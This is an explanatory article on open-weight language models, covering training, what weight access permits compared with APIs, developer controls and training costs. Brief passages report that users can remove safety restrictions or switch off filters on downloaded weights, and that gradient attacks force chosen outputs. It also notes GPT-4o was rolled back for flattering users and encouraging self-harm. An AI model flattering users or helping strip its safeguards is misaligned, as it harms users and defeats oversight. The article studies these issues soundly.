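# Open-weight language models: what publishing the weights lets others take from the training

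## What are model weights, and what does it mean to publish them?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on a very large collection of numbers, called the model's weights. A long process called training adjusts these numbers automatically using a huge amount of text, so no programmer chooses them.

A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests and receive outputs through an application programming interface (API). Or it can make an open-weight release, publishing the weights as files that anyone may download, usually without the training data. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, an OECD publication, put open-weight models at more than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose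 models that others build on) in 2025. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* gives a similar share, 51%, for the 96 models the analyst firm was tracking in 2026.

### Parameters and tokens

A weight, also called a parameter, is one adjustable number inside the model. The architecture is the fixed sequence of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition over large tables of numbers, that combines the parameters with an input to produce an output. This arithmetic produces gibberish when the parameters are random, but training finds values that make it produce working code or a passable sonnet.

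The input and output consist of tokens, which are short units of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. Before the model processes text, software splits it into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. An English token averages roughly four characters. Developers give the size of a training set in tokens and the size of a model in parameters.

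Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each, or about 1.4 terabytes when rounded to 4 bits each, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning that most of its parameters sit in separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of them, so only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. The other blocks still have to be available, since the next token may need them.

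### How training produces the weights

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 published nearly everything about it. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) divides the training into two large parts: one produces a base model, and the other turns it into something people can use.

The first and longest stage is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A loss function then scores the prediction against the token that actually follows. For a text of T tokens the loss is

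L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters together and xₜ for the token at position t. If the model gave the true next token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the sum; at one in a hundred it adds about 4.6. Calculus gives, for every parameter, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the training program moves each parameter a little that way:

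θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

with η a small step size. (Real training programs use more elaborate versions of this step.) Then the next batch of text comes in. Nobody supplies rules of grammar or a list of capital cities. Parameters that encode such things predict text better, so training tends to arrive at them.

Ai2 pretrained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5.5 trillion tokens. It followed this with "midtraining" on smaller, carefully chosen sets of mathematics, code and question-answering text, and then with training on 100 billion tokens meant to accustom the model to long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well continue a question with more questions.

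Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner. Ai2 first trained its base model on prompts paired with good answers, many of which included worked reasoning. It then used pairs of better and worse answers to shift the model towards the better kind. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Each step changes the weights again. Ai2 used one base model to make a version that reasons at length, one that answers briefly, and several for research.

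Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that Ai2 spent on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as its predecessor, Kimi K3, with substantially more post-training. 问舟 reported that the newer model scored +5.1% and the older one +0.9% on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that estimates from real user sessions how far each model outperforms the average. Moonshot also replaced some of the model's internal layers between the two versions, so post-training may not account for the whole gain.

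Two units measure the work of training. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. For the larger Olmo 3, that gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most of this arithmetic. Ettinger and colleagues had 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for those 56 days, which comes to nearly 1.4 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour. That price excludes the research that produced the training recipe.

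FLOP measure the amount of arithmetic, while GPU-hours also depend on the chip's speed and how busy the engineers keep it. Small models need very few of either. *Introducing Olmicro* describes a suite of models that Ai2 released for researchers on 30 November 2026. The smallest has 275 million parameters, and pretraining it takes about a day on eight newer Nvidia B300 chips, or about 200 GPU-hours.

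### Why the dataset can stay behind

Once training ends, the model no longer needs the dataset. Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights*, a software consultancy's history of the subject, explains that running a model takes only the architecture and the weights. The training text affected the model solely by moving its parameters, and whatever effect it had is in their final values. A running model does not look anything up in its training set. (Many products add a web search, but that is separate software.)

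The weights are still a poor substitute for the dataset. The pretraining text of the larger Olmo 3 takes up about 22 terabytes, at roughly four bytes a token, while its weights, at two bytes each, take up 64 gigabytes, roughly 340 times less. A file of that size cannot contain the whole text word for word. It holds patterns that helped with prediction, along with some passages that the model memorized. Someone who downloads the weights also cannot look up in them which books or websites the model was trained on.

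How much this matters is debatable. Scott Logic holds that without the dataset, outsiders cannot study a model or easily modify it. That seems too strong, since Scott Logic also reports, in the same history, that the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to reduce its political censorship, using only the published weights. Ettinger and colleagues argue more narrowly that outsiders who don't know what a model was trained on cannot rule out that the training data included the test questions. A new training method may then look effective when it has merely brought out answers from that data.

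### From API access to open source

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. The table shows three points on it.

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Outputs, in reply to requests | Claude (Anthropic) |
| Open weights | The weights, and enough of the architecture to run them | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
| Open source in the full sense | Weights, training data and code | Olmo 3 (Ai2) |

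The definitions follow *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who helped build the Olmo models. Lambert also points to releases that fall in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much but not all of their training data. Kimi K3 is another mixed case, since *Kimi K3正式开源* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, lists a technical report and three pieces of Moonshot's training infrastructure alongside the weights, but no training data.

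Most open-weight models do not meet the definition of "open source" set by the Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the term's meaning for software since 1998. Companies and journalists often use the term for all of them anyway. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Initiative's definition and found that none included the training-data information it requires. Many also have licences that restrict some commercial uses.

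Besides the final weights of Olmo 3, Ai2 released the exact token mixes it trained on, a larger pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens from which it drew the pretraining mix, the code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training.

Which weights a developer publishes also matters. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, the proceedings of a 2024 convening at Columbia, distinguishes pretrained weights, intermediate checkpoints and weights adapted to a particular task. A developer can release any of these without the others. Alibaba published the finished Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters but, as Ettinger and colleagues note, not the base model it was trained from. Anyone who wants to do the post-training differently has to start from a model that Alibaba has already post-trained.

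Not everyone who can download a model's weights can run the model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) distinguishes availability, which the developer decides, from access, which also depends on hardware, money and skill. Few people own a machine that can hold 1.4 terabytes of weights in memory, let alone 5.6. Many people will therefore use Kimi K3.1 Pro through a company's API, though they can choose which company.

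### A short history of releases

Publishing weights was once normal. OpenAI released the weights of its first GPT model in 2018. In 2019, it initially withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, citing fears of misuse such as spam, and released the model in stages over nine months. In 2020, it offered the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 through an API and kept the weights private.

In February 2023 Meta gave academic researchers access to the weights of a model called LLaMA. The 13-billion-parameter version outscored GPT-3 on many standard tests. According to Scott Logic, someone leaked the weights about a week later, and hobbyists were soon running the model on laptops. Meta had no way to recall the files. In July it published the successor, Llama 2, openly and allowed most commercial uses.

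In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, and DeepSeek's API cost customers about a thirtieth as much. DeepSeek published the weights along with the API, an app and a technical report. Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in one day as investors wondered whether advanced AI would need as many chips as they had assumed. That August, OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss.

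The largest releases of 2026 came mostly from China. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and called it the world's largest open-weight system. Moonshot published the weights ten days later. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, published GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and promised the weights by 4 November; TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported them online on the 5th. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after the announcement, while American developers have often taken a hundred days or more. It attributes the delays more to commercial reasons than to safety reviews, which used to explain them.

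Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). A year earlier Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, had doubted that such releases made economic sense. RedMonk sums up his position as "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Amazon (2026) now says it released the model because business customers want to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data.

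### Three things an outsider may want

Amazon's customers want the model's abilities, such as fixing software or answering support email. Anyone who has the weights and the hardware to run them can use these abilities without extracting anything further.

Other people care about the training text itself. A novelist may want to know whether a model can reproduce her book, and a privacy regulator whether it can reproduce someone's medical details. The weights hold only some passages from the training text, so a particular passage may not be recoverable from them.

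A rival developer may instead want data that would train a similar model. Millions of questions paired with the published model's answers might work, as might a new collection of documents chosen because they have the same effect in training. Such a dataset could be valuable to the rival even if it shared no sentences with the original training data.

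## What can outsiders do with weights that they cannot do through an API?

An API user sends text to someone else's computer and gets text back. Someone with the weights can do the same on a computer they control, and can also inspect or alter everything that happens in between. The difference depends partly on the provider, since an API can return more than text. Researchers call access "black-box" when they see only inputs and outputs, and "white-box" when they can also see and change the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses "grey-box" for arrangements in between, such as an API that also returns probabilities.

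### Running a model privately and keeping it

Running a downloaded model takes suitable hardware. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish local hosting, on the user's own hardware, from managed hosting, where another company runs the model. With local hosting, a hospital can give the model patient records without sending them to anyone. An API provider receives every request, so the customer has to trust its promises about what happens to the data.

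Outsiders can run the model on an air-gapped computer, one with no connection to outside networks. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss, which the US government can use on classified systems without having a relationship with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy.

A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it, whereas API providers retire models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after releasing it. The gpt-oss models, released in the same month as GPT-5, will keep working for anyone who has a copy. Until a model is shut down, API customers can request a dated version of it so that updates do not change their results. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, barring safety or compliance problems, though it gave GPT-4o customers three months. It may retire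 preview models with about two weeks' notice. Anthropic also withdrew two Claude models from its API in June 2026, according to the newsletter article *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, and applications that relied on them had to switch models or stop working.

This is a particular problem for scientists, who need others to be able to repeat their experiments. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had two models each answer a Korean media survey in the role of about 8,000 invented people. They note that researchers can rerun open weights indefinitely, while hosted commercial versions can change over time. They ran their open-weight model, K-EXAONE, through a commercial host, but another team can still download the weights and repeat that half of the study elsewhere. That team could not repeat the other half, which used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash,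 if Google retired the model.

### Reading the probabilities

An ordinary API reply shows the sampled tokens but not the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives, which often number more than 100,000 for each token.

Suppose a model has read "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra a probability of 70%, Sydney 20%, Melbourne 6% and everything else 4%. An API user who receives "Canberra" learns almost nothing about how close the model came to answering "Sydney". The user can send the same request again and count the answers. After n requests, the estimate of a token's true probability p has a standard error, roughly the typical size of the mistake, of

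√(p(1 − p) / n)

Estimating the 20% probability of "Sydney" by sampling, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.01² = 1,600 requests. Someone with the weights can read it off after running the model once. The gap is much larger for rare outputs. A token with a probability of one in 100,000 turns up about once in 100,000 samples, but a single run with the weights gives its probability. This helps people who test models for rare and dangerous behaviour, and Charnock and colleagues expect more accurate estimates from probabilities than from sampling alone.

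Some APIs return part of the distribution. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. That would answer the question about Sydney in one request, but it could easily miss the one-in-100,000 token. Support varies by model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not offer the option.

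OpenAI's option also covers only text that the model writes. With the weights, a user can supply any passage and read the probability that the model assigns to each token in it, given the tokens before it. The training loss is calculated from these probabilities. An unusually low loss on a passage is one possible sign that the model has memorized it.

### Looking inside the model

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. Anyone running the model locally can save them with ordinary software. Interpreting them is harder because, as *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) points out, the networks are so complicated. Researchers still study activations because they may show how a model reached an answer or reveal an ability that its replies do not show.

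Gradients are the directions of change that a training program computes for the parameters. A researcher with the weights can also compute them for the input, to find small changes to a prompt or an image that would make a chosen output more likely. This takes more memory than running the model, because the program has to keep activations from many layers at once. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes what an attacker can do with this access. In one experiment, researchers altered images so that a model reading them produced the output the researchers wanted more than 80% of the time.

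Commercial APIs generally don't return activations or gradients. Even outside evaluators who assess a closed model's safety often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to internals "highly limited".

The limits of an API are partly the developer's choice. Under what researchers call structured access, an API could return activations and gradients while the parameters stayed on the developer's servers. But Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can use such data to reverse-engineer a model, and that log-probabilities alone can reveal details of its size and architecture. If a developer accepted that risk, an API could in principle be nearly as useful as the weights for studying a model's internals, but it could not give customers the same independence from the developer.

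### Changing, compressing and merging

Someone with the weights can set any parameter to any value. Most people do this through further training, either fine-tuning on a fairly small dataset or continued pretraining on a large body of new text. They need data and suitable hardware, and they can choose the loss function, which layers to change and when to stop. They can also edit particular layers. Miller and colleagues cite researchers from Singapore who found several layers in the Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical for safety. Editing those layers made the models better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. Other people change the weights to remove the restrictions.

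Some API providers sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, and the provider uses its own servers to train a separate version of the model that the customer can query. In June 2025 OpenAI's service covered eight models. It offered broadly the same three methods that Ai2 used to post-train Olmo 3, with reinforcement learning available for only one model. Customers could upload up to 512 megabytes of data, or ask for a higher limit, and adjust a few settings such as the number of passes through the data. They could watch the loss and accuracy during training, but they could not examine the altered weights or use their own training method.

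That was enough for a lot of research. At four bytes a token, 512 megabytes is more than 100 million tokens. One paper that Miller and colleagues discuss needed only 3,600 examples to show that GPT-3 failed to infer that "B is A" after learning invented facts of the form "A is B".

OpenAI is now closing the service. In May 2026 it stopped letting new customers train models, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models. Other services have existed, including one for GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but their customers also depend on the provider continuing to offer them.

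Compression makes a model smaller or faster. A user can round the parameters to fewer bits, delete some of them (pruning), or train a smaller model to match the original's output probabilities. Nvidia researchers combined the last two methods to reduce a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to 8 billion, and the result beat other models of similar size on common benchmarks. Another team found that Llama 3 lost a lot of accuracy when its parameters were rounded to very few bits. An API customer can choose a smaller model if the provider offers one, but cannot shrink a model to fit a particular phone.

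Merging combines existing models, sometimes with no further training. In the simplest version the user takes a weighted average of every parameter:

θ = α · θ₁ + (1 − α) · θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two models and α is a number between 0 and 1. The models must have the same architecture, and the method works best if both started from the same base model. One group merged a general-purpose model with a biology model and, with some fine-tuning, reached scores comparable to GPT-3.5 Turbo's on medical benchmarks. Through an API, a customer can pass one model's answer to another for checking, but both models stay as they were.

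Anyone who has the weights can also share copies of the model, modified or not, though the licence may set conditions. Researchers who compress models often publish the compressed versions, so people with modest hardware benefit from work they could not have done themselves. An API customer can share outputs or build a product that sends requests to the model, but cannot share the model itself.

### How researchers use open models

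For the CSET study, Miller and colleagues examined how researchers had actually used eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. They searched for papers that mentioned these models in the title or abstract and reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers for each family, about 550 in all. They found 258 from 2019 to 2024 that needed the weights, including 16 duplicates because some papers used more than one family. They sorted the uses into seven categories and compared them with what people could do through APIs. An eighth category, prompting, covers any work that needs only inputs and outputs.

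| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining internals | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compression | 27% | No |
| Other modifications | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | No |
| Combining models | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Not counted | Yes |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. Three papers did hardware benchmarking, which means measuring how well a model runs on particular chips or devices. This requires the weights because API customers cannot choose the provider's hardware.

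For comparison, the team reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used the models, all by prompting. Since none fine-tuned them, the team searched for papers that had fine-tuned a closed model and found eight, all using OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

The 67% figure is the share of fine-tuning among papers that needed weights, because Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model. The share among all research with open models must be lower. They also judged closed models by the APIs available at the time. OpenAI's service did not yet offer training on pairs of better and worse answers, so they counted such work as needing weights. Still, most of the fine-tuning papers also used more data or more unusual methods than the service allowed, and the five uses marked "No" could not be done through an API at all.

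Much research needs only prompting, including tests of accuracy, bias and safety. Miller and colleagues see good reasons to prefer a closed model for that work, because the best models tend to be closed and researchers using an API don't have to run the model themselves. But the provider may withdraw the model. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-4. GPT-2, which is four years older, was still the most downloaded language model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in CSET's counts for 2024.

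### What the developer gives up

A developer that serves a model only through its own API can log requests, limit how many each customer sends, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. OpenAI, for example, lets businesses that build on its API attach an identifier to each of their users, which helps OpenAI find the person behind a suspicious request. Developers also run filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. None of these controls work on a copy running on someone else's computer. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a user can trivially switch it off.

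The developer also loses the power to undo a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report was getting more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the files or publish a corrected version, but people who already had copies could keep using and sharing them.

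The developer also cannot easily find out where a model has gone. Download counts do not show who uses it or for what, and people fine-tune, merge and republish models under other names. Developers can build a watermark into the weights, a hidden pattern that identifies the model, but existing watermarks can become undetectable after common changes such as rounding or fine-tuning. They can also compare two sets of weights statistically to see whether one descends from the other. Comparing a single pair takes little compute, so this could help a developer that already suspects a particular model. Current methods would need millions of comparisons to map all of Hugging Face, and they do not handle merged models.

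A commercial host of open weights can restore some of these controls for its own customers.

| Control | Developer's own API | Commercial host of open weights | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of requests | Developer can keep them | Host can keep them | Under the user's control |
| Rate limits and bans | Yes | Yes, on that host only | No |
| Input and output filters | Yes | If the host adds them | User can remove them |
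| Patching or withdrawal | For every customer | For the host's customers | Only if the user chooses |
| Knowledge of derivatives | Those on its servers | Those on its servers | None |

When the developer isn't the host, these powers belong to another company, which may have different rules or be in another country. A customer banned by one host can try another or download the weights. Hosts have more influence over how people use the largest models than small ones, because few people can run the largest models themselves.

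## What does it cost to train a competitive model from scratch?

A developer that trains its own model does not depend on anyone else's weights or licence. Companies seldom publish what training costs them, but many publish the number of active parameters and training tokens, which outsiders can use to estimate the computing cost of pretraining.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 is one example of a competitive model. In July 2025, soon after its release, it ranked first among open models and fifth overall on a leaderboard where users vote for the answers they prefer. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of them active for each token, pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

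### From arithmetic to dollars

The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token also works for a mixture of experts, but only the active parameters count, because the others do no arithmetic on that token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. For Kimi K2 this gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, lists the same figure. If all 1.04 trillion parameters worked on every token, the total would be more than 30 times as large.

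Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI newsletter, convert FLOP into dollars with this formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second a chip could do if it never had to wait for data. Moonshot used Nvidia's H800, whose peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and utilization is the fraction of peak speed they actually reach. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

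At 25% utilization, an H800 does about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour. At that rate, Kimi K2's pretraining would take 3.3 million GPU-hours and cost $6.7 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

Olmo 3 provides a check on the 25% utilization figure. Ai2 used about 1.16 million H100 hours, excluding post-training, to do roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800, so Ai2's utilization was about 26%.

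Denain and Wu put utilization between 15% and 35% for pretraining, and the price of a GPU-hour between $1.50 and $3. Across those ranges, the estimate for Kimi K2 varies by a factor of almost five:

| Utilization | GPU-hours | At $1.50 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.6 million | $8.4 million | $11.1 million | $16.7 million |
| 25% | 3.3 million | $5.0 million | $6.7 million | $10.0 million |
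| 35% | 2.4 million | $3.6 million | $4.8 million | $7.2 million |

The cost also depends on numerical precision, because chips do arithmetic faster on 8-bit numbers. For models trained with 8-bit arithmetic, Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 50% higher. Moonshot stored some intermediate values in 8 bits but avoided 8-bit arithmetic because early tests suggested it might make the model worse.

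### What the price of one run leaves out

The $6.7 million covers only the computation for pretraining. It also assumes that a developer can rent as many chips as it needs, already connected. Moonshot's setup needed at least 32 servers with eight GPUs each, because the parameters and gradients alone took up about 6 terabytes of GPU memory. Pretraining would take about 18 months on those 256 GPUs and less than ten weeks on 2,048.

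Buying a cluster costs far more than one training run on it. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the final training run cost $40 million, including electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. A company that owns its chips can reuse them for the next model, but it has to pay the full purchase price up front.

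Post-training adds to the cost. To teach Kimi K2 to use software tools, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, and simulated sessions in which models used them. For programming tasks, it built a system that could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once. Reinforcement learning also requires the model to generate a lot of text, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text, and 1% to 10% in their appendix. The same computation costs five times as much at 5% utilization as at 25%.

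Even text that is free to download can be expensive to prepare. Moonshot used a language model to rewrite factual and mathematical documents so that it could train Kimi K2 on the same material several times without repeating the same wording. In one test, an early version of the model trained on ten rewritings of each document answered 28.9% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 23.8% after ten passes through the originals.

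Rewriting text with a language model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for every token the model reads or writes. A model of Kimi K2's size would need about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to read and rewrite a trillion tokens. That is 4% of the compute used in pretraining, but at 5% utilization it would cost $1.4 million, about a fifth of the cost of pretraining. Licences for books or news archives and wages for people who write and grade examples are additional costs.

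The cost also includes the experiments a developer runs to decide what to train. Moonshot trained a series of small models to decide how many expert blocks Kimi K2 should have, and chose 384, with eight active for each token. In these trials, a model that used 1 in 48 of its blocks for each token reached the same loss with about 41% less compute than a model that used 1 in 8.

Another experiment may have kept the main run from failing. Moonshot trained a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, and some of its internal values grew out of control, which can make training fail. Moonshot added a correction before training the full model, and the loss then fell smoothly through all 15.5 trillion tokens. A full-size run that failed halfway would have wasted about $3.3 million.

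### How much of a research budget goes to final runs

Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' research computing went to final training runs, meaning the pretraining and post-training of models they released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
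| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had to disclose their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later, since companies pay for computing before release. They took each model's compute from Epoch AI's database, or estimated it where the company had disclosed too little, and converted it into dollars with the formula above. To allow for uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilization, price and undisclosed compute. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

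The error bars are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this is probably too low because the research spending still includes the cost of developing Hailuo. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3%, because its disclosed spending covers computing services from other companies but not the hardware it owns.

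If Moonshot's research budget had the same structure, it would total $30 million at MiniMax's ratio, $54 million at Z.ai's and $70 million at OpenAI's. These figures come from dividing the $6.7 million for Kimi K2's pretraining by each company's share. Across the whole range of utilizations and prices, the total could be as little as $16 million or as much as $174 million.

These totals are only a rough guide to what Kimi K2 cost. The shares describe a company's whole research programme, which may include work on several later models, while the $6.7 million leaves out Kimi K2's own post-training. Cottier and colleagues studied the development of individual models and estimated that experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning brought total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. The shares in Denain and Wu's study imply 4 to 10 times. Part of the difference may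 arise because Cottier and colleagues compared compute while Denain and Wu compared spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so they perform less computation per dollar.

Staff are the other large expense. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost, or 19% to 33% excluding equity. Electricity accounted for 2% to 6%. If staff took 29% to 49% of the cost of a model like Kimi K2, the $30 million to $70 million for computing would become a total of roughly $40 million to $140 million. The upper end is probably too high, because Cottier and colleagues assumed American pay and much less computing for experiments.

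### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Many people first heard from DeepSeek that a competitive model could be cheap to train. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, published in December 2024, put the training at 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed $2 an hour. About 96% of those hours went to pretraining. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took slightly more arithmetic than Kimi K2's, but DeepSeek did much of it at 8-bit precision.

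When DeepSeek released R1 a month later, commentators compared this figure, the cost of one training run, with American companies' entire budgets of billions of dollars. DeepSeek had said in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a cost of $294,000 for R1, but this covered only the additional training that turned V3 into a reasoning model, so a developer without a base model like V3 could not have made R1 for that price.

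The $5.6 million was a believable price for what it covered, but it is now two years old, and the largest open models have grown much larger since. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 104 billion active parameters, so pretraining it on as many tokens as Kimi K2 would cost about $22 million at 25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour.

### What the leading companies spend

Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders have to estimate the size of their training runs. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, about 22 and 170 times as much as for Kimi K2. It labels both estimates speculative. On the same chips and at the same price, runs of those sizes would cost about $150 million and $1.1 billion.

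AI companies' total spending is easier to find. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its 2025 spending according to Epoch AI.

These totals also include the cost of running models for customers. The best recent figure for research alone is the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on training models in 2025, when it also spent about $2.7 billion on serving them, according to Epoch AI's reading of reports in *The Information*. If final runs took the same share of training spending as at OpenAI in 2024, they cost Anthropic about $400 million in 2025. Z.ai spent about half that on all its research computing.

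### How far behind are open-weight models?

One indication of what this spending buys is how long ago a closed model was as good as today's best open one. Epoch AI and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) have tried to measure this lag, as have the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

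| Source | Open models | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | The best available on each day from January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 months |

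Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate. It used data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks that models can complete.

Some of the difference comes from when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. A lag measured on release day will therefore usually be shorter than an average over several months, such as Epoch AI's. The lag at release has also varied a lot between models, and Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

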